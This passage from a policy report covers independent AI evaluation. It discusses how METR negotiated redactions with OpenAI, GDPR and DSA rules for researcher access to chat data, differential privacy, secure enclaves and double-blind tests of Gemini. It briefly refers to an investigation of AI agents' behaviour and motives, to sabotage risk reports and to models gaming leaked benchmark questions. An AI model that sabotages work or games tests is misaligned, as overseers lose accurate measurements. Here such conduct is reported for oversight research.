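| Sight of the draft | One week before publication, for information only | Repeated feedback, including on structure and tone |

The first arrangement protected METR's argument better. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. A company could still remove a fact, but it had to decide before seeing how the public report would use it. OpenAI redacted the report itself, so its staff could see which conclusion each sentence supported.

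Having four participating companies also helped, because METR could anonymise a sensitive fact by attributing it to "one of the companies", which wouldn't work with only one participant. But readers can't hold a particular company responsible for what they learn this way.

The option to leave silently was a more serious weakness of the first arrangement. All four companies stayed in METR's report, but one that expected an unflattering result could have left before approving any disclosures, and readers would never have known it had taken part. A simple remedy would be to announce the participants at the start, so that readers would know if a company left.

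At OpenAI, the agreed limits on the investigation's scope probably kept more information from readers than the redactions did. OpenAI chose the period covered, June 26 to July 13, which excluded related incidents during training and a later compromise of its own systems. The investigators agreed not to assess the company's safeguards, internal investigation or planned fixes. They also did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or how it arose in training, although METR had recently said such an investigation could cover both.

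The investigators had planned to spend two days on site with a selection of about 285 transcripts. When they noted in a later draft that their data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300. Stating in a draft what evidence is missing can help evaluators negotiate for more data, provided that the company can't delete the statement.

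Progress towards better terms has been uneven. OpenAI gave up the right to approve the *Frontier Risk Report* in the spring, but in June it still required approval of METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. One possible explanation is that the company has no general policy and each team negotiates its own terms.

### Can readers trust a redaction statement?

Both reports include a redaction statement, in which the evaluator says whether the missing material mattered. The statement in the report on the Hugging Face inquiry says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". METR and OpenAI also agreed on wording to mark particular gaps. Curly brackets show where the investigators had to paraphrase an agent's reasoning, and a note in the text says that OpenAI removed some context about how the main model was trained and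 used.

This is clearly better than a report with invisible cuts. Still, one commenter on the forum LessWrong, where METR's inquiry also appeared, wrote that OpenAI's editorial control meant nobody could call the report independent "in any sense". That goes too far, because the investigators corrected the common account of the agents' motive, and their 91 pages included examples of the agents' messages, which Forlini found missing from OpenAI's own 37-page report. But the commenter had a point about incentives, since the people who decide whether a cut is important also hope that the company will invite them back.

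An evaluator's statement that nothing important was removed from a report gives readers very little assurance if the evaluator rarely objects. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose that companies remove something important from 20 out of every 100 reports. If evaluators always object, the other 80 reports carry the statement and readers can rely on every one. If evaluators object in only 5 cases and let the other 15 pass because each seems debatable, 95 reports carry the statement and 15 of those statements are wrong. A reader who sees the statement then faces a 16% chance that something important is missing, compared with 20% if there were no statements at all.

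METR's own account raises some concern, because it set a fairly high bar for which redactions to resist in the *Frontier Risk Report*, and several interesting supporting details were removed without any mention. But METR also criticises companies that share secrets with it. In March, METR (2026) questioned the strength of several arguments in Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, though it agreed that the overall risk was very low. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR's willingness to publish such criticism makes it more believable when it calls a redaction harmless.

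The statement, as worded, also covers only what mattered to *the evaluator's* conclusions, so even an honest statement can't reassure a reader who has a different question. The investigators at OpenAI were studying what the agents did and why. Details of how OpenAI trained the main model might have been unimportant for that purpose but still the first thing another safety researcher would want to know.

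A review of redactions also doesn't cover evidence that was never in the draft, and a company can avoid redactions by writing more vaguely in the first place. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), for example, examined an Anthropic report that contained no redactions but relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey, and gave only summaries of the results. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out.

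A more useful statement would therefore list what the evaluator requested but didn't receive, the number and type of redactions, and any redactions the evaluator opposed. This would reveal no trade secrets, and it would let readers judge for themselves, at least in part, how important the missing information is.

### What a referee would add

An independent referee would compare the full and redacted versions of a report and say whether the redactions were justified. METR came close to doing this in 2025, when Anthropic gave it both versions of the sabotage report and asked for a public opinion on the scope of the redactions, the reasons for them, the balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's, and whether any redaction was material to METR's disagreements with the report.

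METR found the cuts small and mostly technical, such as details of how Anthropic filters its training data, and agreed that disclosure would plausibly help competitors. But it objected to one gap, because readers needed some of the missing information to understand why METR believed two models had similar abilities. In response, Anthropic added a description of the evidence it had shared with METR but kept the figures secret. A referee should look for this kind of compromise. METR (2026) used the same four criteria for the Opus 4.6 report.

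In those cases, METR was judging redactions to someone else's report. At OpenAI, METR was the author, so it negotiated the redactions itself and then told readers that the result was acceptable. An outside reviewer with no stake in being invited back could have checked that judgement. The bodies that might provide such a reviewer have the same strengths and weaknesses as those that could settle disputes over access.

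OpenAI's decision to allow only thirty of the hundred or more raw reasoning passages would have been a good first case. A referee applying the trade secret test would have asked what each of the others revealed. Some may have exposed a training method, and those should have stayed out. But a limit on the number of passages doesn't identify any secret, and a hundred short passages are far too few to train a rival model on. OpenAI could have argued that each passage adds a little to what competitors can infer about its methods, but it would have had to make that case for each passage to a referee who could reject it.

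The referee would be one more person who could leak the secret, and would need enough technical knowledge to tell a training method from a harmless remark. The review would also delay publication, although a competent person could probably compare two versions of a 91-page report within a few days. The company could shorten the delay by marking each cut with a reason at the time, much as California already requires for published safety documents.

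A referee who sees only the two versions would not see what the company never handed over, which is also the main gap in the redaction statement. The evaluator should therefore also send the referee its original questions and a list of refused requests. In the OpenAI inquiry, that list would have started with the topics excluded from the agreed scope.

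## Protecting personal data in platform records and AI conversations

Companies often cite users' privacy when they refuse to share data. The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers everything a researcher receives about identifiable people, but it mostly sets conditions for sharing and seldom forbids it. Platforms can usually meet those conditions when they share records of what users saw. Chatbot conversations are harder to share safely, and every method of protecting them removes information an evaluator might want.

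### A legal basis for each side

The GDPR lets an organisation collect, share or analyse personal data only if it has one of six legal bases, which include consent, a legal obligation and "legitimate interests". When a platform gives personal data to a university, the platform and the university each need their own legal basis.

Under the European Commission's regulation, Article 40(4) of the DSA creates a legal obligation, which is the company's legal basis for any processing it must do to provide the data in a reasoned request. The company therefore can't refuse on the grounds that its users never consented. It also can't use the request to justify sharing more data than the coordinator specified.

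Researchers must name their own legal basis in the application, and the regulation's preamble lets them choose either a task in the public interest or legitimate interests. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explains both in its consultation draft, *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). A public-interest task needs a foundation in EU or national law, and Finland, France and Sweden are among the countries with suitable laws for research. Public authorities can't rely on legitimate interests for their official tasks, so a state university will normally need the public-interest basis. A private non-profit can use legitimate interests if its research outweighs the harm to the people in the data. The board gives genuine research significant weight in that comparison, even when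 the research is commercial.

Processing sensitive data, such as information about health, religion, politics or sexual orientation, requires a further legal ground. Data that could reveal these things, such as a list of the political pages a person follows, is also sensitive. The regulation's preamble mentions two grounds for researchers, substantial public interest and scientific research, and both depend on an EU or national law that permits the processing. Where no such law exists, the board's draft suggests asking people for explicit consent, which isn't practical for a study of a million TikTok users. Two teams with the same project could therefore get different answers if they work in different countries.

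The Commission may have meant to solve this problem. The regulation's preamble states that the regulation itself satisfies the public-interest ground for processing sensitive data, but does not specify whose processing this covers. The statement comes at the end of a passage about the company's duties, so it may cover only the company's processing, and a cautious applicant should also look for a national law.

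Applicants must also show that they have assessed the risks to the people in the data, for instance with a data protection impact assessment, which sets out what could go wrong and how the team would prevent it. In the board's view, researchers should use anonymous data if it is good enough for their purpose, otherwise data in which codes replace names, and directly identifying data only when strictly necessary. They must also inform people about the research, but the GDPR exempts them where this would take disproportionate effort, as it would for millions of strangers.

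Most AI evaluators work without a reasoned request, so a developer that shares conversations with them has no legal obligation to rely on. The board's draft helps a little by presuming that research is compatible with the purpose for which a company first collected the data, and the company can often keep its original legal basis. But the project must be genuinely scientific, which the board judges by six factors, and a confidential test for a paying client might not qualify.

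The law also makes access easier for contractors than for independent evaluators. A contractor that reads chats on a developer's instructions is a "processor" and works under the developer's legal basis, while an evaluator that chooses its own questions and methods is a "controller" and needs a separate legal basis. This makes sense as privacy law, because someone must be responsible for each decision about the data, but it gives developers another reason to prefer outsiders who follow their instructions.

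### Transfers outside the EU

The GDPR restricts sending personal data out of the EU, and European regulators treat remote viewing from outside the EU as a transfer. A team in Boston that logs into a workspace in Dublin therefore faces the same restrictions as one that downloads the files. If a project involves such a transfer, the coordinator must address the need for a legal mechanism in the reasoned request, and the company must then take the necessary steps.

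The Commission has decided that local law in some countries, including the United Kingdom, protects data well enough. The main EU-US arrangement covers businesses that sign up to it, so an American university or a non-profit such as METR would usually need standard contractual clauses, a template in which the recipient promises European levels of protection. This is routine paperwork for a large university, but the Commission says international transfers may cause a coordinator to exceed its 80 working days. A team with members on both sides of the Atlantic could save time by letting only its European members see personal data and sending the others the statistical results.

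### The board's silence on Article 40

The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which the board adopted in final form on September 17, 2026, have no section on researcher access, though they cover advertising, recommendations, the protection of minors and much else. The 2025 draft had expressly set the subject aside for separate work. When respondents to the consultation pointed out the gap, the EDPB (2026) replied that it would deal with Article 40 separately.

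The board was still aware of the question, but coordinators were deciding applications without specific guidance from the authorities that enforce the GDPR. Consulting those authorities, as the guidelines encourage, helps a coordinator with a single case, but regulators in each country still have to work out their own answer on sensitive data.

### Why conversations are harder to share than posts

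The board's draft lets researchers use sensitive information that people have "manifestly" made public, provided they actively chose to post it. Someone who writes about their depression on an open X account may meet that test, but someone who tells ChatGPT the same thing does not.

The back-and-forth of a conversation can also draw out far more about a person's circumstances than a form or a search box, as *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, by King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), points out. Users upload documents, pictures and voice recordings too. A single request for help with a letter to a landlord might contain an address, a salary, a diagnosis and the landlord's name.

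Users' records often contain personal data about other people who never agreed to its use. European regulators have met this problem in the search data that Google must share with rivals under the Digital Markets Act. In a letter to the Commission, the chair of the European Data Protection Board, Talus (2026), stressed that the Act's anonymisation duty covers only the people who typed the queries, and that the GDPR still fully protects anyone the queries name. Chats will contain many more such people, because users ask chatbots about things like an ex-husband's behaviour or a colleague's drinking. The account settings that govern the user's privacy do not protect the people the user mentions.

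A combination of ordinary details can identify a person even after names are deleted. Suppose a conversation reveals five facts about a user, each true of one person in 20: an occupation, an age band, an illness, a home region and a number of children. If the facts are independent, only one person in 3.2 million (20^5) matches all five. A country of five million would have one or two such people.

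In 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches from some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. Reporters from *The New York Times* soon traced user 4417749 to a woman in Georgia through her searches about her town and her relatives. AI can now identify people this way with little effort. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that its model had conducted with professionals who had agreed to the release. The following month, the privacy researcher Tianshi Li reported that an off-the-shelf AI system with web search had linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to published works, and so to their authors. Scientists who describe their own research are unusually easy to identify, as is anyone who has posted the same story elsewhere under their own name.

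### What users find acceptable

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, 82% of whom rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents considered these conversations more sensitive than emails but less sensitive than text messages. Nearly half had nevertheless asked ChatGPT about health or wellness, and about a quarter had used it for mental health support.

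Each participant then rated, from 0 to 100, the appropriateness of 30 short scenarios in which somebody received their conversations. The researchers randomly varied the recipient, the country, the purpose, the type of conversation and the safeguards. Failing to tell users about the collection lowered the average rating by about 4 points compared with asking for consent. Leaving in personal details lowered it by 2 points, and not anonymising the conversations lowered it by 1.4. It made no detectable difference whether the recipient was a university or an insurance company, or whether the purpose was to study the risks of AI or to personalise advertising.

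This is discouraging for researchers who assume that the public will trust them more than an advertiser. But participants also rated China no differently from the United States, so they may have been skimming after the first dozen scenarios. Consent, anonymisation and the removal of personal details together raised the predicted rating only from 34 to 41, which is still on the disapproving side of 50.

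Users who were only informed gave almost the same ratings as users who were asked for consent, and the 0.4-point difference could easily be due to chance. This finding, which fits European law well, suggests that a clear notice that vetted researchers may study conversations might do nearly as much for public acceptance as a consent form, without restricting a study to people who agree to take part.

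Developers are poorly placed to cite such surveys against research. King and colleagues examined the privacy policies of six large American developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and found that all six appeared to train their models on users' chats by default. Some kept the chats indefinitely. People who dislike one use of their conversations haven't agreed to another, but a company that relies on a default setting for its own purposes can't easily insist that researchers get every user's explicit permission.

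### Removing identifiers

The simplest protection is software that finds names, addresses and account numbers, then deletes them or replaces them with codes. It is cheap and worth using in any project, but it rarely makes conversations legally anonymous.

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026) propose that a dataset is safely anonymous if no one's record is unique, nobody can link a record to information held elsewhere, and nobody can infer anything specific and meaningful about an individual. A dataset that fails one of these tests might still be anonymous, but it needs further analysis. The details could change, since the draft was open for comment until October 30, according to Hunton's *EDPB adopts guidelines on anonymous data, web scraping and blockchain*.

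A "record" here means everything in the dataset known to relate to one person, and the board notes that larger records are more likely to be unique. A chatbot user's record could be two years of conversations. Removing the information that links conversations to the same user makes each record much smaller, but it also prevents researchers from studying anything that develops over time, such as growing emotional dependence.

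In the draft, the board also accepts, following a 2025 judgment of the EU's highest court, that the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. If a company keeps the key that connects codes to accounts, and an independent research team has no realistic means of identifying anyone, the GDPR may not apply to the team's copy, although it still applies to the company's. A contractual promise not to identify people can only supplement technical protection, because parties can change or ignore contracts.

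For raw conversations, this argument will usually fail, since a researcher with a search engine has realistic means of identifying people. It could work for the citation records in the earlier example of a request to OpenAI, because that request left out what users wrote. Even those records need care, since Rijo (2026), in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, reports that the board called Google's click data highly unique.

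### Clio and other summaries

A company can also analyse the conversations itself and share only the patterns. Anthropic built a system called Clio for this purpose and described it in December 2024. An AI model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar descriptions, and a model gives each group a title and a summary. Clio drops groups that contain too few users, and another model checks the remaining summaries for private information. Analysts see a map of topics such as "debug web applications" without opening any conversations.

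In Anthropic's first study, which covered a million conversations with Claude, the largest category was web and mobile app development, at just over 10%. Anthropic also tested Clio on about 20,000 invented conversations with known topics, and Clio recovered the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy. Clio also found a network of accounts producing spam for search engines. No single conversation in the network looked suspicious, so a person reading them one at a time would probably have missed it.

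The rule on small groups protects privacy but can hide the cases a safety researcher most wants to find. If Clio had to drop any group with fewer than 500 users, a chatbot that encouraged 300 people to stop taking their medication would not appear in the results. Clio also has no mathematical guarantee of privacy. Its protection depends on models following instructions, and someone who controlled enough accounts could try to push a rare topic over the threshold.

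Evaluators also have to trust the company's categories. "Relationship advice" might include both a question about a birthday present and a plan to stalk someone. A developer could reduce this problem by letting outsiders write the questions the model answers about each conversation, and by running the same questions on invented conversations with known answers so the outsiders could measure the error rate. They would learn how often Claude gives dangerous medical advice, as defined by criteria they had chosen and tested, without reading anyone's medical history.

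### Differential privacy, with a worked count

Even a simple total can expose someone. If a company reports that 15 users in a town discussed an illness, then reports 14 after one user closes an account, anyone who knows who left can infer that this person discussed the illness. Differential privacy guards against this by adding random noise to each result, which puts a provable limit on what the result can reveal about one person.

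Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one person's data is missing from D′. A method M is differentially private, with privacy parameter ε (epsilon), if for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

Adding or removing one person's data can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. At ε = 0.5, that factor is about 1.65. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that you were in the data could raise that estimate to at most 62% after seeing the result. A smaller ε gives stronger protection but requires more noise.

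The noise added to a count usually comes from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off equally on both sides. Its spread depends on its scale, which is the most one person can change the count, divided by ε. With ε = 0.5, the scale is 1/0.5 = 2 if each person adds at most one record, and 50/0.5 = 100 if each adds at most 50. The noise stays within three times the scale about 95% of the time.

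Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a chatbot gave a strict diet plan to someone who had mentioned an eating disorder. The table shows the range in which the published number would fall 95% of the time.

| Conversations in a month | True count | One record per person (scale 2) | Up to 50 per person (scale 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole country | 12,000 | 11,994 to 12,006 | 11,700 to 12,300 |
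| One region | 400 | 394 to 406 | 100 to 700 |
| One town | 15 | 9 to 21 | −285 to 315 |

The national figure remains usable in both columns. With the larger noise, the regional figure shows little more than that the problem exists there, and the town's figure is useless. Comparisons are less reliable because each count has its own noise. With a noise scale of 100, the difference between two counts has a standard deviation of 200. An evaluator could still detect a fall from 12,000 to 11,000 after the developer fixed the problem, but couldn't tell whether a region with a count of 400 really had more cases than a region with a count of 250.

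The evaluator can remove most of the noise by asking how many *people* received such a plan. Each person then changes the answer by at most one, however often they chat, so the noise scale drops from 100 to 2. However, the evaluator can't distinguish someone who asked once from someone who asked every night. This hardly matters in a study of diet plans, but it could hide the main finding in a study of dependence.

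Each further question about the same people weakens their privacy protection. Ten counts at ε = 0.5 add up to ε = 5, which is a very weak guarantee because e^5 is about 148. To keep the total at 0.5, the company would have to run each count at ε = 0.05, with ten times the noise. An evaluator who explores the data before settling on a question will soon use up the privacy budget, so it helps to practise on invented records first.

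The method can't produce a readable conversation with the private details removed, and a noisy total won't show an evaluator how a chatbot talked someone into something. In its usual form, the method protects the person whose account is in the data but not the people that person talks about. If 30 pupils complain to a chatbot about the same teacher, removing one pupil's account still leaves 29 complaints about that teacher in the data.

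### Social Science One

The best-known attempt to apply differential privacy to platform research began in April 2018, weeks after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy used an academic's app to obtain the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Professors Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford founded Social Science One to give researchers safer access. Academics would choose the projects, charitable foundations would pay for them, and Facebook would supply the data but have no veto over the findings.

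Its main product was to be a dataset of the web links people shared on Facebook. King and Persily expected this to take two months, but it took twenty. Facebook's lawyers and engineers worried about privacy law and another scandal, and partway through the company decided to add differential privacy, which nobody had applied to a dataset of this kind. In August 2019 the funders gave Facebook a month to deliver or lose their support. That December, with most of the data still missing, the project's European advisers publicly called the situation untenable.

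Facebook released the dataset in February 2020. It covered 38 million links that users had publicly shared more than about 100 times. For each link, it gave the number of people who saw, clicked and shared it, by month, country, age and gender. The overall ε, under a slightly looser definition than the one above, was roughly 1.9 for 99% of users, and the most active 1% had weaker protection.

The noise was much larger for views than for clicks because an active user may see tens of thousands of links. Its standard deviation was about 2,200 for views and 40 for clicks in every cell of the table. If 100,000 women in one age group saw a link in one month, the count was still usable, with an error of about 4% either way. If only 1,000 saw it, the noise was typically larger than the count. The dataset could therefore show which stories spread widely among older Americans, but not how a rumour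 spread in a small country.

Statisticians could correct for the noise because Facebook had published the amount, but the dataset also contained a mistake they didn't know about. In 2021, Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed that its figures didn't match a report Facebook had issued on its most viewed content. The company then admitted that the dataset left out American users whose political leanings it had not been able to detect, about half of its US users. By then, researchers had been using the data to study political misinformation for well over a year.

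Facebook called the omission a technical error and apologised. The added noise may have made it harder to spot, because researchers already expected the numbers to be slightly off. The DSA still has no routine check that would catch a similar omission. A company that adds noise should at least let a trusted outsider compare a few totals with the original records.

### CDT's options and what companies have released

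In August 2024, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), the American parent of CDT Europe, considered how these methods might apply to chatbots. In *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), it complained that AI companies gave researchers no information about how people used their products. For example, when Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering questions about elections, nobody outside the company could tell whether the misinformation this prevented outweighed the useful answers it blocked. The report set out three ways to give researchers information about usage.

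The first is for users to donate their chat histories. Nicholas wanted companies to build a donation button, and lawmakers to protect researchers whose tools collect chats with the user's permission but without the company's. Donation has a clear basis in consent, although a donor can't consent for the ex-husband. It has already produced some of the few public collections of real chats. For one of them, WildChat, researchers offered people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to have their conversations published. But Tran and colleagues cite later analyses that found passport numbers and health conditions in such collections. A donation project should remove personal details even after people consent, and let donors withdraw conversations they had forgotten about.

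The second option is a transparency report with statistics on how people use a system in areas such as health and education. This carries little risk to privacy, but the company decides what to count and may choose statistics that make it look good. Companies have since made the most progress on this option. Anthropic has used Clio since February 2025 to publish its Economic Index, with downloadable data on the kinds of work people do with Claude. In September 2025, OpenAI and outside economists published a study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations that software had classified without anyone reading them. Only 1.9% of the messages concerned relationships or personal reflection.

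A month later OpenAI released a more troubling figure. In a given week, about 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The company deserves credit for publishing the estimate, which outsiders could not have made and cannot check. If the classifier missed half the cases, the true number would be 2.4 million, and if it wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, two thirds of the 1.2 million would be false alarms.

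Nicholas's third option, direct access to chat logs, would allow such a check but carries the greatest risk. He suggested that companies start with pilots and combine legal protection with technical methods such as differential privacy, though he conceded that these might never be good enough. Logs also may not reveal a user's intent. The same request for an email demanding an unpaid debt could come from a fraudster or a shy creditor.

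A vetted team could check the suicide estimate by reading 500 flagged conversations and 5,000 unflagged ones, rather than millions of logs, and calculating how often the classifier was wrong. The team would work in a controlled workspace, with names removed from the conversations. Because missed cases are so rare, it should take most of the unflagged conversations from those the classifier scored as borderline. The team might be able to request this data under the DSA once OpenAI's new duties apply, if ChatGPT's designation covers the chat function.

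### Twenty million conversations by court order

Another legal route, litigation, has already led to direct access on a very large scale. American courts can order each side in a lawsuit to hand over relevant evidence. *The New York Times* and other publishers, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in a federal court in New York, wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to remove identifying details from a random sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024 and hand them over. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026.

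OpenAI had itself proposed a sample of 20 million conversations when the publishers asked for more, but it wanted to search the sample and hand over only the relevant ones. It argued that 99.99% had nothing to do with the case, which would leave about 2,000 that did. The judges decided that the remaining conversations mattered too, because they could show how rare copying was and support OpenAI's own defence. They considered users' privacy and found enough protection in the reduced size of the sample, the removal of identifiers and a protective order, which restricts who may see the material and for what purpose.

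A European coordinator would probably have asked for more. Each item in the sample is a whole conversation, so a determined reader could still identify many users, and the EDPB warns companies in its draft not to call data "de-identified" when people can still be identified from it. Under the DSA, a team would have to explain why it couldn't have OpenAI's computers search for matching passages and then inspect only a smaller sample of the rest itself. Users in the American case had no way to opt out, and most probably don't know that their conversations might be included.

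Researchers would still envy parts of the court's approach. The judges could compel OpenAI to comply, and they heard and settled its objections within two months. They also placed restrictions on the readers to make up for imperfect anonymisation, an approach that European law allows only in part. But the publishers' lawyers may use the 20 million conversations only for the lawsuit. If they find a pattern of dangerous medical advice, the protective order gives them no right to publish it.

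## Secure environments for data analysis and model testing

In a secure environment, researchers analyse data or test a model on a computer that limits what they can see and take away. This can physically stop them from copying data, whereas the protective order in the American copyright case only lets the court punish lawyers who misuse the ChatGPT conversations. Secure environments work well for statistics but are harder to use for AI models, partly because evaluators also have secrets to protect.

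### Three forms of access under the DSA

The European Commission's regulation describes three forms of access. The company can send the data to the researchers, who store it themselves. It can place the data in a secure processing environment, which either the company or a third party runs. The coordinator can also specify another arrangement that the company sets up or supports, which could include methods the regulation doesn't describe, such as running the researchers' code on the company's servers.

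Sending evaluators a copy is the simplest option, but it gives the company the least control because a file can't be recalled once strangers have downloaded it. In February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA language model to approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the leak as an example of accidental exposure.

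A coordinator that chooses a secure processing environment must obtain documents showing that its operator does five things:

- sets access conditions that minimise the risk of anyone reading, copying, changing or removing data without permission
- gives each researcher an individual identity and access only to the data in the reasoned request
- keeps logs that identify users for as long as an audit might need them
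- provides enough computing power for the project
- monitors whether these measures work

Without the duty to provide computing power, an operator could ruin a study by offering a machine too slow to finish it. Meeting this duty would cost far more for AI testing than for most platform research, as METR's $400,000 of model credits for six days' work suggests.

The logs deter misuse, but a company that runs the environment itself could also learn from them which hypothesis the researchers are testing and which result they rechecked, months before publication. The regulation has no rule on who may read the logs. When the Commission's own experts evaluate an AI model, the Commission can require the developer to turn off its logging. A coordinator could protect researchers in a similar way by choosing a third-party operator and letting the company see the logs only after a suspected breach.

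Researchers may also need to bring outside data into the secure environment. Under the regulation's preamble, they should be able to combine a company's data with other sources, so a team studying local news on TikTok might need to upload its own list of outlets. An environment that blocked all uploads would prevent this, so the team should mention the list in its application.

### Running code on data the researcher cannot see

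In a secure processing environment, researchers can usually look at the records. Remote analysis is stricter, because they send in a program and see only its results. The non-profit OpenMined has built free software for this, called PySyft. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a video platform recommends conspiracy videos to teenagers more often than to adults:

1. The company loads the real records onto a secure server and gives the researcher mock data, which has the same columns but invented values.
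2. The researcher uses the mock data to write a program that calculates, for each age group, the share of recommended videos with a conspiracy label.
3. The researcher submits the program and explains its purpose.
4. The company reads the program. It would reject one that printed individual rows, or one that calculated an "average" for a group of one person.
5. The program runs on the real records.
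6. Someone checks the output, and the researcher receives two percentages.

OpenMined tried this method with Dailymotion in 2023, in the pilot on sexually suggestive videos. The pilot was part of a Christchurch Call initiative that ran similar projects with Twitter and LinkedIn. The Call is a coalition of governments, online companies and civil society groups formed after the 2019 terrorist attack in New Zealand. Much of the DSA's first year went into paperwork, but Beers and Toner write that Dailymotion didn't need an extensive legal review, because the researchers never saw its data.

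Mock data, however, lacks the unexpected flaws of real data. If the real records give no age for 40% of viewers, a program written on tidy mock records may drop those viewers without warning. Someone who could see the real table would notice the missing ages immediately. Researchers can reduce this risk by first running a program that counts the records and the missing values in each column. A similar count might have revealed that Facebook's dataset of shared links left out about half of the company's American users.

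The company's power to approve programs is a bigger concern. Beers and Toner note that in every deployment so far, the owner could refuse any question. That is natural in a voluntary pilot, but under the DSA it would give companies a veto over each program, which Article 40 does not allow them. A coordinator that ordered remote analysis should therefore limit the company's review to whether the code would leak protected data, and set a deadline. Even with quick reviews, a team that needs 30 programs would wait 12 weeks if the company took two working days over each.

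Remote analysis therefore suits a small number of questions that researchers can specify in advance, especially if added noise (differential privacy) protects the individuals behind each count. It doesn't suit work that requires reading the underlying text, such as checking OpenAI's estimate of how common suicidal conversations are.

### Why evaluators hide their questions

In the Dailymotion pilot, only the company had information to protect. Evaluators testing an AI model often need to keep their questions secret too, because a model that has seen them in training can score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of 31 models.

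An evaluator who tests a closed model through its API sends every question to the developer in plain text. Even if the developer promises in good faith not to keep the questions, one misconfigured log could carry them into the next model's training data. Some questions are also dangerous in themselves, such as a government's list of the hardest steps in making a pathogen. Beers and Toner add that auditing firms could treat their questions as intellectual property, which they can't do if every client gets a copy.

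The evaluator could avoid the problem by running the model on its own computers, but then the developer would have to hand over the weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside evaluation of closed models won't work well unless it protects both sides' privacy.

Evaluators' secrets are also much smaller than developers'. A thousand test questions of 200 characters each fill only 0.2 megabytes. A limit on the size of outgoing files that protected a model's weights would therefore not protect the questions. The environment has to stop the developer from receiving any of the evaluator's text.

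### Confidential computing and attestation

Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or on its way across a network, but a computer normally has to decrypt the data in memory to work on it, and whoever controls the computer can read it there. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes a protected area of the computer, called an enclave, that encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a calculation requires it. The computer's owner can then rent it out without being able to see what the customer is doing.

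The customer still needs to know which software is running inside, since a program in the enclave could simply send the data to someone else. Attestation is the process of proving this from a distance. Trask and colleagues describe how it works:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip. The chip uses it to sign messages, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check the signatures.
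2. As the enclave starts, it calculates a hash of each layer of software. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different one.
3. The customer sends a random number and asks for a report. The chip signs a report containing that number and the hashes, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.
4. The customer compares the hashes with those of the software it expected, and releases its data only if they all match.

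The customer can learn the right hashes by building the software from its public source code. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that everyone who follows the same steps gets an identical file. Otherwise the customer knows that the enclave is running some fixed program, but not which one.

An enclave designed to protect one customer from a cloud company can also protect two customers from each other. The developer and the evaluator both check the enclave's report, approve the code, and upload their secrets. The enclave runs the test, releases the result to the recipients they agreed on, and shuts down.

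The developer's code for running the model may be a trade secret, but the evaluator won't want to approve code it can't read. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list. Each is a basic operation, such as adding two grids of numbers, that can't send anything out of the enclave. The evaluator then knows that the hidden code can't copy the test questions to the developer, even without knowing what the code calculates.

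### The double-blind tests of Gemini

The UK AI Safety Institute's 2024 rehearsal with Anthropic used only five rows of data, and the evaluation took less than two hours once everything was in the enclave. Anthropic could read the institute's code but not its questions.

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first such tests with real secrets on both sides (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model whose weights Google keeps secret. AVERI tested it with questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions, which no model had ever processed, covered topics including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute separately tested whether the model would produce content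 harmful in Singapore's context.

Both tests used PySyft and an enclave in Google's cloud, and AVERI's ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Google streamed the weights into the enclave. AVERI encrypted its questions before sending them and decrypted the answers so that its own staff could judge them. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google could not see the questions or answers.

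The technical report gives no scores, so outsiders did not learn how safe the model is. The test showed only that the procedure worked and that the lawyers and security staff of several organisations agreed to it. A developer that wants credit for an independent test should agree beforehand that the evaluator may publish the results.

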